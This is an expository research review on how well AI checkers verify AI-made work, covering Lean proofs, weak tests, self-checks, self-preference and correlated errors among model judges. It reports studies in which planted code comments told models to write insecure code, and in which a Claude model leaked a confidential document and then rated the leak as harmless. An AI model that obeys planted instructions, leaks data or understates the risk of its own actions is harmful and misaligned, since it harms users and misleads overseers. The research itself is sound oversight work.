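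Fermat's theorem is an easy case because its statement is short: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic used a comparison program to confirm that Claude had proved the version of this statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and reports that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has been formalising the theorem himself, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and ran the comparison too. On a machine with 96 cores, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib.

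The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, takes more work to state. It says that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. To know that Lean has checked the right theorem, someone has to make sure that the families and exceptions are defined correctly. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that formalised the original proof, about 15,000 pages long, in 24 days. Checking the definitions is still far less work than reading the 43 million lines of the Lean proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that the work also revealed a problem that human reviewers had missed in a published argument for one of the theorems involved. They avoided the problem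 by taking another route.

The checking program can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that made Lean display a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked.

For software, the hard part is often specifying what the program should do. A developer might ask for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A whole application may have thousands of such requirements, many of them unwritten.

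### Tests with holes in them

Most code has tests instead of a proof. A test checks particular cases, so a wrong program can pass if the tests leave out the cases where it fails. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how this limits a system that keeps trying until its tests pass. They took solutions that had passed the original tests for short programming tasks and ran them against a much larger set of tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A solution that turned every number into a whole number passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

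Solutions from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger set. Some models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their passing solutions were wrong, and retrying doesn't make a passing solution more likely to be right.

Retries can even make the results worse, because the easy tasks finish early and later attempts go to the hard ones. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks on the first attempt. On each of the other 30, every attempt has a 2% chance of being right and a 4% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. If the system keeps trying, it will eventually deliver 10 more right solutions and 20 wrong ones. If a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the 20 wrong solutions cancel out the value of all 80 right ones.

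When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that ratio of harm to benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation were free. At high enough ratios, the best choice was not to use the model at all. Those models are now old, and better ones produce fewer wrong solutions that pass, but the limit still applies whenever a checker sometimes accepts wrong work. With a sound checker, retrying can only help, and wrongly rejecting a correct answer just leads to another attempt.

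### Hard problems and strong makers

A language model's rate of false acceptance also changes with the work it is checking. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to more than 4,000 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Checkers accepted correct answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones. This seems to be partly because a checker often works out its own answer and compares the two. On a hard problem, its own answer is more likely to be wrong, which leads it to reject a correct one. A checker that works this way is doing the task again, so checking is no easier than doing the work.

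The share of errors a checker caught depended mainly on which model had made them. On maths problems, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' solutions often contained contradictions, which made their mistakes easier to spot. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looked sound.

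A better maker therefore reduces verifier gain both by making fewer errors and by making errors that are harder to see. Suppose the Qwen2.5 checker accepts 95% of correct answers from either maker. If the weaker maker is right 60% of the time, checking raises accuracy to about 82%, but if the stronger maker is right 90% of the time, checking raises accuracy only to about 91%. Song and colleagues had found the same pattern when they varied the maker and the checker separately.

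A stronger checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On very easy or very hard problems, and on answers from strong makers, GPT-4o improved the results little more than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did. A good checker can still bring a smaller maker close to a larger one. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut the gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. None of the models Zhou and colleagues tested is current, though they report that the effect of the maker's strength also held for models trained to reason at length.

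### Giving the checker a source

When a checker doesn't know a fact, adding more checkers may not help, because they may not know it either. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, asked three small models from different families whether short claims were true, after altering a number or a name in half of them. Without sources, a majority of the panel accepted 42.7% of the claims with a wrong number and 11.9% of those with a wrong name.

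Many systems check a claim further only when their judges disagree, so they miss false claims that all the judges accept. JuryProbe's panel of three models unanimously accepted false claims far more often than it would have if the judges had erred independently. JuryProbe first measures how often the judges miss the same errors on a sample of claims whose truth is known. If they do so too often, the same models check every majority-accepted claim again, this time with a trusted source.

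Giving the models sources reduced false acceptance to zero for both kinds of error. The improvement came entirely from the sources, because comparing a claim with a text is much easier than remembering whether the claim is true. The models hadn't learned anything or become more independent, and the statistics on shared errors only determined when to use the sources. Sources also helped a panel of larger models, which accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims without them and 2 when it could read the abstracts of the relevant papers.

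Checking only the accepted claims against a source took 38% to 50% as many extra model calls as checking every claim. But it didn't recover true claims that the panel had already rejected. The system accepted only 58% of the true claims in the test with altered numbers and 64% in the test with altered names. The same models accepted all of them when given a source for every claim.

Those sources were close to ideal, because each one directly contradicted the altered claim. Zhou and Lin also tried a basic keyword search on the scientific claims, which often missed the relevant evidence. False acceptance still fell from 21% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims dropped from about 60% to about 30%. Sources can also distract a checker from faults in the claim itself. The panel accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory claims without sources and 13.8% when it had a source for every claim.

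## How separate the checker has to be

A source helps a checker because it supplies evidence that the maker's answer doesn't contain. When there is no source, a developer can still make the checker more separate from the maker. The easiest way is to open a new session with the same model. Using a different model takes more work, especially if it comes from another company. Several studies have measured the effects of these steps, but few compare them directly.

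### Leaving the conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate the same work higher when the conversation presents it as their own. Models wrote patches (small code changes) for real problems in open-source projects, then rated how correct each patch was. The projects' tests showed which patches worked. In some runs, the model wrote and rated its patch in the same reply. In others, the patch appeared as the model's previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. For comparison, the user presented the patch in a fresh context.

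The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous message, and to 0.89 when the patch and rating were in the same reply. Given one working and one faulty patch, GPT-5 ranked them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a fresh context and about 11 times in 100 in the same reply. Most of the drop came from faulty patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

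Testing a self-check on a fixed set of examples the model didn't write can make it look more reliable than it will be in use. The bias was strongest when a model rated work it had actually produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, presented as if Claude had written them in its previous message, the AUROC was still 0.99.

The bias also affected judgements about safety. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code files with instructions to write insecure code, and kept only the patches in which the model followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulated office, a Claude Opus model sometimes leaked a confidential document and rated the leak 0 out of 10 for risk, although it had rated the same action 9 or 10 in a fresh context. Large increases in the risk rating were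 five to ten times rarer than large decreases.

Moving the work to a fresh context reduced the bias, while giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget didn't do so consistently. Using a fresh context takes little extra compute, although the model has to process the material again.

Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch made little difference. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect with ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Selections scored 0.43 points higher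 on average when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because a shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale is proportionally only slightly larger than half a point out of 10. Judging story ideas also depends more on taste than judging code does. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label moved overall scores by only about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Still, a checker rarely needs to know who wrote the work, so developers lose little by withholding that information.

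*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) documents a related failure in which models often left an error in their own output even though they corrected the same error when it came from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this shortfall in correcting their own errors averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models were evidently able to fix many of these errors but didn't begin correcting them.

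A fresh context may help less when the checker has to list faults in a longer piece of work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had the same model review them. Each review's F1 score combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its comments that matched a planted error. A fresh session that saw only the work scored 28.6%, and a review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for a second review in the original session gave a score of 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session.

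Song planted the errors, so Claude wasn't looking for its own mistakes, where Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias. The experiment was also small. Song excluded one run because its records couldn't be verified, and including it would have given the fresh session a significant advantage over a single review in the original session.

### The same weights in a fresh context

A fresh context removes the conversation, but the checker still has the weights that produced the mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each of six small open models answer questions about medical images, then judge its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

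That alone could mean these models are lenient with everyone. The researchers therefore had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, without revealing who had written them, which produced more than 122,000 judgements. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, they found that every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high as for the others' wrong answers. At those odds, a checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

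Hiding the proposed answer is another way to make a self-check more independent. The model solves the problem again from scratch, and a mismatch between the two answers indicates a possible error. But when the first answer was wrong, the second repeated the error, or was compatible with it, 79% of the time. In a stricter count, only about 8% of the second answers were correct. A model that misreads an image will often misread it the same way again, even if it can't see its first answer.

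Jin and colleagues did find a way to get a better check from the same weights, by giving the model a narrower question. Suppose a model has said that a shadow on a chest X-ray is in the left lung, and its self-check has accepted that answer. Their method, MirageCheck, then works as follows:

1. The model answers again in a fresh context, without seeing its first answer. This time it says the right lung.
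2. Without the image, the model turns the disagreement into a neutral question about which lung contains the shadow.
3. In another fresh context, the model sees the image and that question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. The model matches this record to one of the two answers, without knowing which came first. The original answer stands only if the record supports it.

The second answer doesn't count as a vote against the first. It only helps to identify what to look for in the image.

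In the best rival method that judged independently of the proposed answer, the model described the image before seeing that answer. MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points lower in the paper's main comparison, although the averages in one of its tables imply a difference of about 19 points. A checker can lower this rate simply by rejecting more answers, but MirageCheck also raised the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, from 57.8% to 61.2%. A coin toss would score 50%, so the improved check was still weak.

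MirageCheck also rejected more correct answers than an ordinary self-check. On one of the five datasets, the share of correct answers rejected rose from 15% to 31%, while the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 72% to 40%. The method needed about nine model calls per answer, but the extra calls don't explain the improvement. On two of the datasets, a majority vote among nine ordinary self-checks accepted 76% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck.

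The benefit was modest when the models used the verdicts to revise their answers. After five rounds with ordinary self-checks, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it finished at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the decline but barely improved accuracy overall.

Medical images seem to be particularly difficult. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on them than on general images. The 71% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would accept its own faulty code or proofs.

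### Favouritism or shared mistakes

A model that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one may not know which is right. Researchers often explain lenient self-checks by self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output when it acts as a judge. Hiding the author might be enough if self-preference were the main problem, but it might not help a model that can't tell which answer is right.

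Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge favours the substitute just as often, authorship can't be the reason. They applied this test to the methods of four earlier studies and found that poor judgement accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On maths problems, the preference nearly disappeared.

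Some self-preference remained in larger models from the Qwen2.5 family. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the 72-billion-parameter version preferred its own wrong answer to a better one 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it preferred another model's wrong answer. The judges in this study were mostly older models.

Newer models showed little self-preference when Chae and colleagues had them rate unlabelled story selections. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, but some models had made better selections, which most judges rated highly. No overall self-preference remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Models might still show self-preference when rating ordinary text, because they could recognise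 their own style, which was absent from these selections.

The medical models favoured both their own right answers and their own wrong ones. But in a test with equal numbers of each, the preference was on average about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, with large differences between models. General favouritism therefore doesn't fully explain why they accepted their own errors. Jin and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but a model that repeats its mistakes when it solves a problem again would accept its own errors even without favouritism. Hiding which model wrote the answer wouldn't help with such mistakes. The checker would need different weights, a narrower question or outside evidence.

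### Going to another family

Lu and colleagues compared self-checks with checks by models from the same family and from other families, on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy among accepted answers, was smallest for self-checks and largest for checks by models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

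Two models from different companies can still produce very similar answers, so Lu and colleagues measured similarity. They converted each model's solutions into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and compared them problem by problem. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers from makers whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain from checking was smaller. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

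Some evidence suggests that judges also favour models from their own family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge text about images, judges built on Qwen mostly favoured the output of other Qwen-based models.

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions and found that training the models to reason made their self-checks less useful. The trained models solved more problems and were better at checking work from other model families, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers.

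Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a later self-check to find. They counted phrases such as "let me check" and found them common in outputs from Qwen3 and DeepSeek but rare in those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which fits this explanation. The evidence is limited to this comparison of four model families, which differ in many other ways. If the explanation is right, a small gain from a second self-check doesn't mean self-checking is useless, because the model's first answer already benefited from it.

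The comparison between self-checks and cross-family checks also fails to control for the maker's strength. When a strong model checks itself, it is checking a strong maker's work, while its average across other families includes work from weaker makers. Strong makers err less often and their errors are harder to spot, so strong models would gain less from self-checks than from cross-family checks even if sharing weights did no harm.

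This objection applies less to Jin and colleagues' results, because they compared how different checkers treat the same wrong answers and allowed for differences between makers. Their results support the view that sharing weights does harm, but don't show how much of the cross-family advantage Lu and colleagues found comes from avoiding shared weights.

Lu and colleagues tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, on short questions with known answers. Their checkers judged each answer right or wrong and didn't have to find faults in a large program. Verifier gain also assumes unlimited attempts, so a system that allows only a few may improve less.

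### Tests with commercial models

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers from different companies on the same 30 pieces of work with planted errors. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly differently from a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the work. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude, so being from another model family was evidently not enough to make a weak reviewer useful.

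One review by Claude and one by a model from another company together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, has a feature called Rubber Duck that uses a model from another family to criticise the agent's plans, code and tests. GitHub tested it on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects. With GPT-5.4 as its reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between its score without a reviewer and the score of the larger Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the reviewer found a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which removed three of four categories from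 every search without an error message.

GitHub attributes the benefit to the second model family's different blind spots, but its announcement includes no test in which another Claude session did the reviewing, so any second review might have closed part of the gap. In May 2026, GitHub added the reverse pairing, in which Claude reviews the work of GPT models.

### What each comparison isolates

The studies differ in which kind of separation they vary and in how recent their models are:

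| Study | What the researchers varied | What they held fixed | Most recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Whether the work appeared in the model's own turn | The checker and the work | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Chae and colleagues | The stated author | The checker and the work | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Jin and colleagues | Whether the checker had produced the wrong answer | The answers, the prompt and a fresh context | Small open models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 |
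| Lu and colleagues | The relationship between maker and checker | The problems and the checking instructions | Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Song | The reviewing model, among other things | The work and the planted errors | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 |

The evidence is clearest for moving the check outside the conversation, because Khullar and colleagues could show the same patch to the same model in two ways. The effect of changing the checker's model family can't be tested on its own, because a model from another company also differs in ability and training. Lu and colleagues' similarity scores and Song's test with two GPT-5.4 reviews only partly address this problem.

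Researchers have therefore tested some fairly recent frontier models with labels and planted errors. The evidence that models accept their own mistakes more readily in a fresh context comes mainly from open models. Jin and colleagues studied small ones, but Lu and colleagues found the same tendency in a group that included models with up to 72 billion parameters. Roytburg and colleagues found that a Qwen model of that size favoured its own wrong answers. None of these studies includes GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which GitHub was testing as code reviewers by October 2026.

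## Whether different models make different mistakes

A model from another company can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose two models each get 10% of items wrong. If their failures are independent, meaning that one model's failure tells you nothing about the other's, both fail on 10% of 10%, or 1% of items. If the failures tend to coincide, the figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

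P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the models are independent. Two models with the same failure rate that always fail together have a correlation of 1. If both rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.4, the probability that both models fail is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

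Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong. If their errors were independent, the second model would get 90 of the first model's 100 missed items right. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, it gets only 54 right, and both models fail on the other 46. Halving the correlation to 0.2 would cut these joint failures to 28. Halving both models' failure rates and leaving the correlation at 0.4 would cut them to about 22, so more accurate models can help more than more varied ones.

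The formula counts two different wrong answers as a joint failure. This overstates the risk for a system that compares answers, because any disagreement shows that something is wrong.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers had often assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

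In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each worked alone to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

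Of the 27 programs, 23 handled more than 99.9% of the cases correctly, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those two angles. Roughly half of the faults involved at least two programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch mistakes that only one programmer makes but miss those that many make. If this also applies to AI-written code, two AI reviewers may be more likely to miss the same mistakes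 in code that has passed its tests than in a first draft.

Extra versions were still useful. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that systems in which three of the programs voted were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some trios were worse than some single programs. Cost was always a major obstacle to the method. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

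### Hard inputs and different methods

Two programs can fail on the same input even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are hard for everyone. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this effect. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 inputs are hard, and every program has a 50% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on about 100 inputs, or 10%. If two programs fail independently on each hard input, both fail on about a quarter of the hard inputs. That is about 50 of the 1,000 inputs, or 5%, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would give 1%.

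In general, if θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.04. Both programs fail together as often as independence predicts only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

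The programs in this model all come from the same kind of development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when developers must use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The variance then becomes a covariance, a measure of how far the same inputs are hard for both:

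P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Suppose methods A and B each have 200 hard inputs out of 1,000, and a program built with either method fails only on its hard inputs, with a 50% chance on each. If 40 inputs are hard for both methods, the two programs fail together on about 10, which is the 1% that independence predicts. If no input is hard for both, they never fail together. Programs built with different methods can therefore fail together less often than independence predicts. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) shows that, other things being equal, the worst case is when the same inputs are hard for both methods, as Eckhardt and Lee described.

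Engineers can rarely estimate how hard each input is, so these models can't predict how often a particular pair of programs will fail together. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that someone has to measure the reliability of the actual system.

### How alike language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 language models made the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

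On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about 7 percentage points, as did sharing an architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Choosing a checker from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that it is a different model.

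Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. This overrated weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the marking model had got wrong.

Good models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity after removing the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

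similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would choose the same wrong option on just over 1%, so they would be expected to agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near-tie.

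Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

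The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Flawed questions and answer keys may explain part of this trend. As models improve, these flaws account for more of the answers still marked "wrong", and good models would tend to give the same answers to those questions. Even so, the trend gives reason to doubt that different companies' models will make less similar mistakes as they improve.

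*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasting, reports an even higher correlation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Citing earlier research, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

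But 0.77 doesn't belong in the formula for joint failure, because it partly reflects how unpredictable the events were. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so the same outcome is part of every model's error. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, however differently they had reasoned.

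### Nine judges, about two votes

Many developers use a panel of models and accept the majority verdict, expecting the models' mistakes to cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides. The nine judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.

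The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey sampling, where *k* is the number of judges:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.391, this panel's nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes (*n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). The first five alone are worth nearly two. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of a single model were worth even less, about 1.4 independent forecasters, though on a different task.

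Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the more plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

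The best judge matched or beat the panel every time. On the MNLI pairs, removing any one of six judges would have made the panel more accurate. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

However, finding the best judge requires knowing the right answers, and the best judge varied by dataset. Qwen3-32B did best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on SNLI and RewardBench. The average judge was right on only about 67% of the MNLI pairs, so a developer choosing a judge blindly would have done better with the panel. When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% when at least one disagreed. But if the judges had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

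Choosing judges from different families only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60.

### From ambiguous sentences to code and proofs

For each sentence pair, the answer chosen by the largest number of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Kohli deliberately included equal numbers of pairs on which the annotators disagreed a lot and pairs on which they mostly agreed. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI pairs, and for 22 of those, no answer was chosen by more than half of the annotators. Some of these shared errors were probably reasonable readings of an unclear sentence.

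Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers, it was worth 1.99.

Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item, and these were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The random draws made the human votes on any one item independent, so their worth fell short of ten only because some items were harder or more ambiguous than others, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. The models' votes fell further short, so the models must also share mistakes for other reasons.

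Kohli cautions that the correlation may be different in code review. Majority vote is also a poor way to settle a code review, because a reviewer who finds a bug can point to the line or write a failing test, and others can then confirm the bug even if they all missed it. Suppose two reviewers each miss half of the faults, with a correlation of 0.4 between their misses. They both miss the same 35% of faults, so together they find 65%, compared with 50% for one reviewer. Correlated reviewers can therefore be worth having if someone can check their findings. This is consistent with the gains from pairing reviewers in Song's test with planted errors and in GitHub's benchmark.

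In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a lone correct answer is much less useful when nobody knows which model to believe. On questions with four options, 15 random guessers would include a correct answer about as often.

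Proofs are more like code in this respect, because a critic can identify the step that fails. Huang, Tang and colleagues' study of GPT-5-mini fits this view, since rejecting a proof after any single complaint worked much better than taking a majority vote. But shared blind spots are still a danger, as Knight and Leveson's programmers overlooked the same cases even though their code had definite right answers.

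### What might lower the correlation

Choosing a checker from a different vendor does little by itself to prevent shared mistakes, even though Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checkers in other model families. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.26 in pairs from different families and 0.36 in pairs from the same family. Yet both models in a cross-family pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for a same-family pair. With another kind of probe, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Individual pairs differed far more, with both models accepting anywhere from 0.5% to 29% of the false claims. A developer would learn more by testing a particular pair on claims with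 known answers than by looking at who made the models.

Superficial changes to the instructions don't seem to help either. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options and made the models' output more random, but the number of effective votes hardly changed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them from 0.39 to 0.46.

One way to apply Littlewood and Miller's argument is to give checkers different methods of finding errors. Aircraft designers similarly install instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. In code review, one checker could read the change while another runs the program. For a research report, one could examine the argument while another opens the cited sources. A fairly weak check can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a reader misses 10% of faults and a set of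 tests misses 30%. If they fail independently, both miss 3% of faults, compared with 4.6% for two readers who each miss 10% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.4.

Using different evidence can also help keep checkers from making the same mistakes. The sources in Zhou and Lin's JuryProbe made every judge on the panel more accurate, but a misleading source could have fooled them all. Checkers that look for their own evidence are less exposed to this risk, unless they all find the same source.

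Developers can also vary the question. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, this reveals that both have made a mistake, without the need for an answer key. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught 30% to 78% of the false claims both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

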